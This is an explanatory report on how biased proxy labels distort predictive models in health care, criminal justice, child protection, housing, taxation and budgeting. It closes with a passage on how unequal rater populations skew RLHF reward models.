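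Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference unless the data include information about it. It also cannot create a better label, so if all the available labels are distorted, experts still have to produce new ones. AEquity is most useful for deciding which labels to investigate, and a developer should then check the preferred label against an outside measure of need.

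### Leaving out a misleading input

If a better label isn't available, a developer can sometimes improve the ranking by removing an input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved when this works. Let Y be the true quantity, such as illness, and Y′ the label. One model predicts Y′ from inputs X and Z, and a simpler one uses only X. If both predict the label as well as their inputs allow, the larger model's average squared error in predicting Y, minus the simpler model's, equals

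(variation in Y′ that Z explains beyond X) − 2 × (covariance of the larger model's predictions with Y, given X)

The first term is never negative and measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people with the same X. This spread helps only if it follows the true quantity closely enough. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding Z makes the predictions of Y worse unless it leaves them unchanged.

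Suppose two patients each had $6,000 in medical bills last year. One has 3 conditions and lives near a clinic, where patients receive $2,000 of care a year per condition. The other has 4 conditions and lives far from the clinic, where patients receive $1,500 of care a year per condition. The number of conditions a patient has tends to move toward the average, which is 4 here, so suppose that next year each patient will on average be halfway between their current number and 4.

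| Patient | Expected conditions next year | Expected cost next year | Prediction from past bills and distance | Prediction from past bills only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the clinic | 3.5 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $6,500 |
| Far from the clinic | 4.0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

Distance improves the cost prediction but puts the healthier patient first. Without it, the two patients tie, which is still wrong but better than the reverse order. Dividing the dollar predictions by $1,750, the average cost per condition, gives predictions of illness. Their average squared error is 0.29 with distance and 0.06 without it. The formula gives about the same difference. Distance adds 0.08 to the variation in the predictions, and the covariance with illness is −0.07, so the error rises by 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22.

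Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first illustrated the result with an artificial model of arrests. Offending and the level of policing in a person's neighborhood each had a standardized effect of 0.4 on arrests. The covariance between a person's offending in the first and second periods was also 0.4, and neighborhood had no effect on offending. Among people with the same number of past arrests, heavier policing had a covariance of +0.310 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending. The second covariance is negative because people in heavily policed areas build up the same arrest record with fewer offenses.

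Leaving neighborhood out can make the model more accurate even if neighborhood affects offending. The formulas in the paper's supplement imply that the simpler model remains more accurate until that effect reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests.

The researchers then used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019 to compare two models that predicted re-arrest. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated offending under different assumptions. The simpler model ranked people better if those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The larger model did better if they were sufficiently more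 likely to. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was correct.

In the synthetic health records, the smaller model that found more high-need patients also selected more Black patients at every program size. The theorem concerns squared error, so it does not guarantee a better ranking. But the health and arrest examples show that the ranking can also improve.

To use the theorem, a developer has to know how an input relates to need among people who are alike on the other inputs. The developer can't learn this from the label, so they must rely on knowledge of how the records arose or measure need directly for at least some people.

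### How large would the error have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much error in the recorded label would overturn a result based on it. Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS by looking for the number of "hidden recidivists," people who reoffended without an arrest. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended and had missed some White ones.

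COMPAS could fail a calibration test it had passed if as few as 20 White defendants were hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, the minimum rose to 30. If about 7% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, COMPAS could fail a second version of the test no matter how they were distributed.

A score that looks biased may also be fair if the labels contain a small error. The researchers built another score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If arrests had missed 1,001 White reoffenders, or 6.9% of all White people who reoffended, the score could have been well calibrated.

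These figures are limits on what is possible, not estimates of what is likely, because they assume the most damaging or most helpful arrangement of hidden recidivists. The range between them is often wide. Judged by re-arrest, COMPAS ranked 69% of pairs of White defendants correctly. If 5% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, the true figure for reoffending could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If 12% were, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, it could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%.

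The assumption that police miss more White reoffenders is also more plausible for drug offenses than for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues show how to remove this assumption, but the analyst still has to supply a plausible error rate for each group, perhaps from surveys in which people report their own offenses. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) calls their work one of the earliest sensitivity analyses in research on fair machine learning and extends the approach with causal models.

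### Correcting for known errors

With a good estimate of the error rates, a developer can correct the predictions. For a yes-or-no label, let p be the true share of people with high need, f the share of people without high need whom the label wrongly marks as having it, and m the share of people with high need whom it misses. The recorded share, r, is

r = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

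p = (r − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

A label's error rates can change when a decision changes the record. Enrolling a patient in a care program may lead to closer supervision and more appointments, which raise the patient's bills. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that the error rates in the health cost data differed between program patients and the full population. Among patients in the program, the cost label wrongly marked 64% of those without high need as having it and missed 13% of those with high need. In the full population, the rates were 37% and 38%. Part of the difference may be because the hospital had chosen patients with high predicted costs for the program.

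Suppose 75% of a group of enrolled patients have high costs. With the error rates for enrolled patients, the estimated share with high need is (0.75 − 0.64) ÷ 0.23, or 48%. With the rates for the full population, it is (0.75 − 0.37) ÷ 0.25, or 152%, which is impossible. Even the first estimate is fragile, because dividing by 0.23 multiplies any error in the recorded share by more than four.

Guerdan and colleagues' method estimates what would happen to each person with the treatment and without it. During training, it accounts for the error rates and gives more weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented among those who received the treatment in question. In simulations where the researchers supplied the correct error rates, its predictions were 73% to 75% accurate, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. When the method had to estimate the rates, accuracy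 fell to between 65% and 69%.

Estimating the two error rates requires two outside facts, which the researchers call anchors. A developer might know that some patients cannot have the condition, that others certainly have it, or how common it is overall. For example, if 10% of the patients who cannot have the condition are still labeled positive, f is 10%.

The correction can fail if its anchor is wrong. The researchers tested the method on 12,994 people from an Oregon experiment that had offered public health insurance by lottery. They treated a new diagnosis of a chronic condition as the true outcome and deliberately changed some of the labels. The method worked well when it used the overall rate and the assumption that some people had no risk. It worked poorly when it assumed that some people were certain to get a diagnosis, because the highest estimated risk was only about 85%.

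A more serious limitation for label bias is that the method, in its basic form, assumes the same error rates for everyone who receives the same treatment. This rules out the racial differences that made the cost label unfair. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the method with others that allow error rates to differ by group, but a developer would then need reliable anchors for each group. The method also assumes that the data include everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome.

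*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses additional measures to separate the true outcome from errors in reporting it. This works only if the cause of the reporting errors does not affect the additional measures. To correct labels based on medical bills this way, a developer would again need a measure of illness that does not depend on access to care.

### Labels from random audits

An agency that can examine people at random doesn't have to guess how its usual records were produced. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random, but most of its audits target returns it suspects are wrong, and it learns nothing from those about the returns it doesn't choose. It conducts most of these targeted audits by mail and usually rejects a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities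 in Tax Audits* that failing to reply doesn't prove the claim was wrong, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Low-income people may have trouble understanding the letter, finding the documents or getting expert help. A label based on these audits would therefore partly measure whether taxpayers were able to respond.

The IRS also selects a small random sample of returns for a nearly line-by-line examination. These examinations made up about 2% of audits for the 2014 tax year. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of them to investigate why the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods.

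Much of the difference came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. The researchers simulated several ways of choosing 1.45% of these claimants for audit, the actual rate in 2014. Some were designed to find wrongly claimed credits, which was the declared aim of the main IRS program for selecting these claimants. Others were designed to find all underreported tax.

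| Claimants chosen for the highest | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted amount of wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual amount of wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted amount of all underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial difference reversed when the target changed. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and those errors produce large credit adjustments. The people who underreported the most tax were often business owners who hid so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. Choosing returns by predicted underreporting would have found an average of $10,164 per audited return, compared with $5,952 for predicted credit errors.

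Changing the target meant deciding which violations matter, and accurate labels are not enough to make that decision. The random audits also showed that choosing returns by predicted credit errors produced a larger racial gap than choosing them by actual errors. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check family relationships, and certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

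The new target would also make audits more expensive. The share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and each of these costs the IRS about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other returns from people claiming the credit. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the additional tax found would far exceed the extra expense.

Few other institutions can copy this approach fully. A hospital can invite a random sample of patients for an examination but cannot require them to come, and no court can discover every crime committed by a random sample of defendants. Where the true label is possible but expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a small group. Even if the group is too small to train a model, a developer can use its labels to check which inputs improve predictions of need.

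## What happened when other systems in use changed what they predict?

New targets changed who got priority, but their effect usually can't be separated from that of other changes made at the same time. Child protection officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stopped predicting new reports of neglect and now predict only whether a judge will remove a child from home. The county's housing program rejected shelter use as a label in 2020 and later adopted it. England's health service adds an allowance for unmet need to a budget formula based on past use. In Washington State, a care program switched some clinics from ranking patients by risk to ranking them by how much it expected to help them. The company running the program also ran the study of the switch, which reported far fewer hospital visits.

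### Child protection: from new reports to removals

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, state law requires an investigation if the report involves abuse or severe neglect. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, such as those about truancy or parents' drug use, and they dismissed 52% of these between 2010 and 2016. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20 for these calls, based on county records about the family, including earlier child protection cases and time in jail.

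The developers wanted to predict future abuse and neglect, which no record fully captures. Their 2017 report, reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), explains why they rejected two fairly direct labels. Deaths and critical injuries were too rare, with only 21 usable cases in about five years. Official findings of maltreatment were not very meaningfully defined for the discretionary calls.

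That left events that depend on the child protection system, and the developers built models to predict two of them. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff dismissed the call. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if staff investigated. The developers reasoned that staff can safely dismiss a call if nobody will need to call again, and should investigate if the child may be in enough danger to require removal. In the county's records, 53% of children in dismissed calls were reported again within two years, and 13% of children in investigated calls entered foster care.

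Staff saw only one number, the highest score that either model gave any child in the call. If the highest scores in a call were 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, staff saw 15. A high chance of a new report therefore looked the same as a high chance of removal.

The county dropped the model that predicted new reports in December 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that a high score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation that prompts repeated calls about the same issue. Black children were also more overrepresented in initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to overrepresent them too. Hotline staff thought the calls this model scored highest were less suitable for investigation. When the researchers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the model that predicted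 new reports added nothing to the model that predicted removals. This comparison is the best evidence for the change because it doesn't depend on the agency's own records or its staff's impressions.

The discarded label had the same fault as an arrest record. It recorded new reports, which require somebody to notice a family and call, so families who have more contact with teachers, social workers or hostile relatives will be reported more often even when the level of danger is the same.

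A removal is harder to trigger because a judge has to order it, but it is still an official decision. In *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compares it to an arrest, because a removal doesn't necessarily mean anyone mistreated the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the concern is valid and that a model trained on removals may predict how the system will respond instead of the underlying danger. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a field experiment with a similar tool, defends the label as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in agencies' own records.

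The ACLU's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, also objects that the tool influences the outcome it predicts, creating a feedback loop. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to a child's removal, and the removal then counts as a correct prediction. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in a review of research on such tools, points out that investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence them once an investigation begins. This weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it, because caseworkers are unlikely to find grounds for removing a child from a family they never visit.

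The loop could not have affected the labels for the 2018 version, because its training records ended on July 31, 2016, just before the county began using the tool. The loop could affect any version trained on later records. The 2018 version also had a selective labels problem. The developers trained it only on the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which staff had chosen to investigate, but it scored every discretionary call, including the kinds that staff had usually dismissed.

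### Does the removal score find children in danger?

Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the new version against records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. They compared high-risk referrals with all others, using the county's definition of high risk, which is based mainly on a score of 18 or more. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a later hospital visit after a high-risk referral divided by the odds after any other referral.

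| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score is associated with injuries, but less strongly for Black children than for others. This may be because officials remove Black children at lower levels of danger, which would raise their scores without any increase in injuries. The odds ratios cannot confirm this, because they compare high-risk referrals with other referrals within each group. A direct test would compare injury rates between Black children and other children who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for illness.

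The researchers included cancer because abuse doesn't cause it, so a good score should not predict it. They found no strong link overall and concluded that the tool was identifying only the risk of abuse-related injuries. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was higher than the one for abuse, and its confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excluded 1. Cancer is rare in children, so this may be due to chance, or the score may partly reflect how much contact families have with hospitals and other services.

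No published comparison isolates the effect of changing the label. The county replaced several inputs and the statistical method at the same time, and introduced rules that made investigation the default for the highest scores. The evaluations compare having a tool with having none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarizes two independent studies and one that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers. The table shows how much of the gap between Black and White children disappeared. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

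| Study | Investigations | Cases opened | Removals | Hospital stays for injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford evaluation, Allegheny County | 32% | 92%* | 100% | not measured |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny County | 46%* | 91%* | 73%* | not measured |
| Mills and colleagues, a Colorado county | 50%* | not reported | not reported | 56%* |

These results count against the claim that a tool trained on removals must widen racial gaps, but the 100% figure was not statistically significant. The Stanford researchers also compared a period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021, when other policies changed and the pandemic began. They tried to account for these changes by looking at reports that must be investigated by law, for which the tool plays no part. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% for discretionary reports and by 18.4% for mandatory ones,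 so the tool probably caused little of that decline.

The Colorado study is the most informative of the three because it was a randomized trial and one of its outcomes, hospital stays for injury, is not a child protection decision. But it compared using a tool with using no tool, so it cannot show whether removal is a better label than an alternative.

The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years," but the county's methodology reports describe the label as removal by court order. Obermeyer had criticized companies that predict health costs for a similar practice.

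### Homelessness: a label rejected and then adopted

The same county uses a model to decide who gets long-term housing. In 2019 the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible homeless households, but only about 800 places became available. Staff ranked people with a questionnaire that could take 45 minutes and asked about subjects such as self-harm and exchanging sex for money. In August 2020 the county replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which uses existing records to calculate a score from 1 to 10.

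Future homelessness, an obvious label, could not be measured directly. *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020) explains that the county recorded contact with homelessness services, but not homelessness itself. About 85% of people who asked for long-term housing and didn't get it had no further contact within a year. Some had presumably found a home, while others may have been sleeping in a car or on a friend's sofa. The records didn't show which, and a model that treated all of them as housed would give low scores to homeless people who avoid shelters.

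The researchers tried three definitions of long-term homelessness based on these records. The resulting models were less accurate than models of other harms and did poorly when checked against outside measures, so the researchers decided to predict harms that housing might prevent. They considered four harms, each within a year: a stay in a psychiatric hospital, more than four emergency room visits, a jail booking, and use of addiction services.

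They recognized that these labels also depend on access, since sick people without transportation may go to the emergency room less often. They therefore checked the labels against deaths. People in the top tenth of the psychiatric model's scores were 2.20 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else. The ratio was 2.55 for the emergency-visit model, 1.82 for the jail model and 1.53 for the addiction-services model.

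The researchers dropped addiction services, partly because the last figure was not statistically different from 1. That reason is weak, since the figure's confidence interval (0.85 to 2.78) overlapped heavily with the others. Their better reason was that people who use addiction services have a serious problem but are also getting help for it. A model that predicts treatment could rank them above people with the same addiction who have never been able to get treatment.

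The county has since added homelessness back to the outcomes it predicts. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an updated model in which any shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers within a year makes up half of the score. The other three harms contribute a sixth each. The department had evidence that long-term housing effectively eliminates the risk of future homelessness, and concluded that the people most likely to become homeless again were the most likely to be helped. The earlier model ranked a person who later used these services above one who didn't only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The new version does so 68% of the time.

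The table shows how many of the people scored 8 to 10 by each version later had each outcome.

| Outcome | Earlier model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 15% | 17% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 34% | 34% |
| Jail booking | 28% | 28% |
| Shelter stay or outreach contact | 41% | 56% |
| Death | 4.5% | 4.4% |

With the new label, the model was therefore almost as good as before at finding people at risk of the other harms. The department also retrained the model on about twice as many records, so the label may not account for all the changes.

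Women ranked lower after the update. Their share of single people with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of the families most likely to get housing fell from 83% to 71%. The racial makeup hardly changed. The department attributes the shift to a difference in risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women had a shelter or outreach contact within a year. It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources."

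That conclusion depends on whether the records measure homelessness equally well for men and women. If homeless women more often stay with relatives or an abusive partner to avoid a shelter, part of the 12-point difference comes from access rather than need. The update reports no test of this. The county gives separate priority to people fleeing domestic violence, which may protect some of the women the label misses if they are willing to tell staff about the violence.

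The county has also explored using predictions of future homelessness to distribute emergency rent payments. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) notes that such programs usually serve whoever applies first. The paper's model instead ranks people facing eviction by their risk of future homelessness, and it performed at least 20% better than simpler ways of setting priorities. It could also identify people who had not asked for help, so a person's priority would depend less on knowing about the program and applying early.

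### Health budgets: allowing for care that people did not get

Health systems use similar predictions to divide money between populations. NHS England distributes most of the budget for local health services using a formula that estimates each area's need for care. Statisticians fit the formula to records of past use and cost, so it can underestimate need where access to care is poor.

The formula deals with part of this problem by including measures of local supply, such as how close people live to a hospital. When the statisticians calculate each area's budget, they set these measures to the national average, so that an area doesn't get less money because it has had fewer services. This corrects only for the differences in access that they have measured, so it doesn't account for people who live near a hospital but don't go, perhaps because they can't take time off work or don't expect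 good treatment.

NHS England therefore distributes a fixed share of the money according to death rates instead of past use. It originally used deaths before the age of 75 and later moved to deaths that prevention or good care could have avoided. The share has been 10% for most local services and 15% for primary care. Suppose an area would get 1% of the national budget based on past use and 1.5% based on avoidable deaths. With a 10% adjustment, it gets

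0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 1.05%

of the budget, or 5% more than it would have received without the adjustment. The size of the adjustment is a judgment, because nobody has a reliable measure of how much care people needed and didn't get.

Some evidence suggests that moving money in this direction helps. In *The Impact of NHS Resource Allocation Policy in England in 2001–11 on Mortality Amenable to Healthcare*, Barr, Bambra and Whitehead (2014) studied a decade in which the government increased health budgets faster in deprived areas. The gap between deprived and affluent areas in deaths that health care can prevent narrowed during that decade. They attributed a reduction of 35 deaths per 100,000 men and 16 per 100,000 women to the extra money. They compared areas over time without a randomized control group, so other programs aimed at the same places may explain some of the improvement. The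 study also covers an earlier policy, not the current adjustment.

In the United States, the government and other payers pay private health plans a set amount for each member, based on a formula fitted to past spending. In *Data Transformations to Improve the Performance of Health Plan Payment Methods*, Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019) propose changing the spending data before fitting the formula, so that it predicts what spending should be instead of what it was. This is a form of relabeling, because the inputs and the fitting procedure can stay the same.

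In the example of the two groups with unequal care, plans spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $1,500 on group B. Under a formula that distinguishes the groups, a plan receives $6,000 for a group B patient with 4 conditions. A plan that gave this patient the same care as a group A patient would spend $8,000 and lose $2,000. Plans therefore have a reason to keep spending $1,500 per condition on group B, and that spending becomes the data for the next formula. If the payer adds $500 per condition to group B's records before fitting the formula, the payment rises to $8,000 and the loss disappears.

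Bergquist and colleagues applied the idea to Medicare data, correcting in one case for too little care for people with chronic illnesses and in another for differences between richer and poorer areas. The best method depended on the problem, because each method also changed payments for people it was not meant to affect. We cannot tell from existing data how plans would respond to new payments. A plan that receives an extra $2,000 for a patient no longer loses money by providing the missing care, but it could also keep the money. The payer also has to decide on the $500, which it cannot work out from spending records alone.

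### Washington State: from risk to expected benefit

In all of these cases, officials use a label meant to represent need or risk, and then assume, as hospitals do in care management, that the people with the highest scores should get help first. A program in Washington State instead tested predicting how much difference the help would make.

The program serves adults with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The company Waymark runs it for clinics in the Providence health system. Its community health workers, pharmacists, therapists and care coordinators contact patients, help them get their medications, arrange appointments and transportation, and help them apply for food and housing. Health plans pay Waymark out of the savings when emergency room visits and hospital stays fall.

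*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,266 patients whose predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay was in the top 30%. From May to August 2024, every clinic ranked patients by that risk. From September to December, clinics serving 4,694 of the patients switched to ranking by predicted benefit, while clinics serving the other 4,572 kept ranking by risk. Staff received a monthly list without knowing which method had produced it.

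The two targets can be written in the same terms. Let Y₀ be the number of visits a patient would make without the program and Y₁ the number with it. Then

risk = expected Y₀

benefit = expected Y₀ − expected Y₁

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the program, so the data contain no label for the benefit. The researchers estimated it with a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides people into small groups with similar characteristics and compares those who received help with those who didn't. They trained it on patients who had and had not taken part in the program earlier in 2024. The estimates could be wrong if people who agreed to take part differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture, such as motivation.

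The new ranking put very different people at the top. Only 20.4% of patients overlapped between the top thirds of the two lists. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about a third, so among these high-risk patients, higher risk was not a sign of higher expected benefit. Two doctors who reviewed the lists found that the risk ranking favored people with many chronic conditions and frequent hospital visits, while the benefit ranking favored people with newer or milder illness who had recently had a problem, such as a drug their insurer refused to cover or the loss of reliable access to food.

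Patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5 (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 72 to 113), or about half the expected rate. A member-month is one person enrolled for one month. The 2,845 patients who had at least one session with the care team had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months than the expected 356.7.

### How far to trust the result

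The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Both groups of clinics offered the same services and reached similar shares of their patients, so the entire reduction should have come from contacting different people. About 31% of patients took part. If the program prevented 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months among them and none among the rest, the reduction across all patients would be about 64, not 92.4. The other 28 or so would have to come from people who never had a session. Chance could explain this mismatch, since the margins of error are wide, but something else may also have changed at the clinics that switched.

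Waymark and Providence chose which clinics would switch based on each clinic's readiness and whether it had enough past data. Before the researchers matched similar patients, 18.5% of those at the switching clinics were Black, compared with 8.9% at the others. The two groups had almost identical visit rates before the change, and the researchers compared changes over time, which removes the effect of any difference that stayed constant. They also found no difference between the clinics among lower-risk patients who were not eligible for the program, which makes a general change at the clinics less likely. But they calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain away the result if it were associated with both the choice of clinics and the number of visits by a ratio of 1.5. They consider an association of that size substantial, but it is not implausible in a comparison of two sets of clinics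 over four months.

All but one of the authors work for Waymark and hold stock options, and the company could profit from the algorithm. A randomized trial run by an outside group would be much stronger evidence. Earlier randomized trials of care management have had mixed results, and one found that a well-known program in Camden, New Jersey, did not reduce hospital use. Sheth and colleagues suggest that some programs may have failed because they chose the wrong patients. This is plausible, but their study cannot establish it for those programs.

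### Does the person in greatest need benefit most?

Whether ranking patients by risk finds those who would benefit most depends on the service. A patient's benefit is their risk multiplied by the share of that risk the service removes. Suppose one patient would make 6 emergency visits in a year and the service would prevent 10% of them, while another would make 3 visits and the service would prevent 40%. Helping the first patient would prevent 0.6 visits, and helping the second would prevent 1.2. Ranking by risk works only if the share prevented doesn't fall too steeply as risk rises.

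In care management, the benefit of extra help may fall steeply as risk rises. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose future costs are high but who cannot use help with appointments or medication. Someone who has just started taking insulin may have a lower risk but gain much more from a pharmacist's advice.

Housing is different because it directly supplies what the person lacks. If a home removes nearly all the risk of homelessness, as Allegheny County's housing department believes, the people with the highest risk also benefit most. The county's brief *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* supports this, reporting that most people in shelters leave on their own within weeks, so prioritizing them reduces homelessness less than prioritizing people who would otherwise stay a long time. In this case, a label that identifies need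 also identifies benefit, to the extent that shelter records capture need.

Child protection is harder to fit into either approach. The Allegheny tool's developers wrote in 2017 that an investigation can both help and harm a family. A high chance of removal may be a sign that a child is in danger, but not that an investigation would make the child safer. A score for benefit would have to estimate what happens to similar children with and without an investigation, using an outcome such as injuries instead of removals.

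Even with perfect predictions of benefit, some people would prefer to rank patients by need. They might argue that the sickest patients have the strongest claim to help, even if helping other patients would prevent more hospital visits. Others would reply that giving a place in a program to someone it cannot help leaves another person's need unmet. Part of this disagreement comes from measuring benefit too narrowly. A dying patient may gain comfort from a care team without going to the hospital any less often, and a model trained on hospital visits would predict no benefit for that patient.

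The Washington label also has the access problem that the older labels had, because a visit is a record of care. Two patients might each have 3 medical crises in a year without the program. One goes to the emergency room every time, while the other lives far away and goes half the time. If the program prevents 40% of crises for both, recorded visits fall by 1.2 for the first patient and 0.6 for the second. The model will rank the second patient lower, although the program helps both equally. If the program arranges transportation and the second patient starts going to the hospital when necessary, visits may even rise, and the model will treat the improvement as harm.

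The study could not have detected much of this. It included only patients with a high predicted number of visits, which excluded most people who were sick but rarely reached a hospital before the benefit ranking began. The estimated reductions were 64.7 visits per 1,000 member-months for Black patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 106.1 for White patients. These figures did not differ significantly, and their margins of error are wide. If there is a real difference, the program may have helped some groups less, or it may have prevented as many crises among them but fewer of those crises would have led to a recorded visit.

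## How do unequal conditions enter the feedback that trains reward models?

Unequal conditions can affect both who gives feedback and what they record. Many people affected by an AI system never get to judge its answers, and some of the people who judge them are poorly paid, pressed to work fast, and exposed to distressing material. Researchers have measured these inequalities and have also found that reward models, which learn from the feedback and then guide the training of AI systems, handle some groups' language and preferences less accurately than others'. But the claim that the inequalities cause these differences in accuracy is still mostly an inference.

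### From a rater's choice to a trained system

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow users' requests.
2. Raters compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Each choice is a preference label, and developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
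3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that it writes more of the kind that score well.

Feedback from raters is now only one part of training. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can reward answers that a computer has checked, so raters' opinions matter less. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For example, someone panicking about a presentation could get brisk instructions or a warm, reassuring reply. Which is better is a matter of opinion, so the reply that training favors depends on whom the developer asks.

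Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers, and the formula is the logistic function of their difference. If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favor of A makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

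Suppose half the people a system will affect prefer A by a gap of 1, and the other half prefer B by the same gap. People in the first half choose A 73.1% of the time, and people in the second half choose it 26.9% of the time. But 90% of the raters come from the first half. Across all the labels, the share preferring A is

0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 68.5%

and the gap that the reward model learns is

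ln(0.685 ÷ 0.315) = 0.78

If each half had supplied the same number of labels, A would have won half the comparisons and the gap would have been zero. As with medical bills, neither more labels from the same source nor a test on held-out labels would reveal the problem.

The last step of training can enlarge the difference. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out what happens if training strikes the ideal balance between reward and penalty. It multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by

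e^(gap ÷ λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the language model was equally likely to write either answer at first and λ is 0.25, a gap of 0.78 makes the odds about 22 to 1. The system then writes A 96% of the time, although half the people affected prefer B. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

### Who are the paid raters?

Developers publish little about their paid raters, and the most detailed figures are old. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of AI companies' documents, describes the raters in a 2022 Anthropic study. All were based in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. Anthropic had looked for the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing site, and this method favored people with a lot of time for the work. For its later Claude 3 and Claude 4 models,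 the company disclosed only that it uses several "data work platforms," which hire and manage the workers. So outsiders cannot calculate how far its current raters differ from its users.

In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, a center for this kind of work, for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Verifying user preferences was part of the work for 33 of them. Of all 134 respondents, 51 said they worked or had worked directly for OpenAI, 35 for Meta and 24 for Google. The researchers recruited them through a messaging channel organized by a workers' collective, so the survey cannot show what share of all raters are Kenyan.

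It does show that today's raters may not resemble the educated Americans of 2022. Some groups of low-paid workers in poorer countries may now make up a larger share of raters than of the users whose answers they judge. The direction of any resulting bias is also uncertain because companies give raters written criteria, so a label partly records what the company asked for. A Kenyan rater who carefully applies an American company's criteria may contribute little of a Kenyan perspective.

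### Which users can give feedback?

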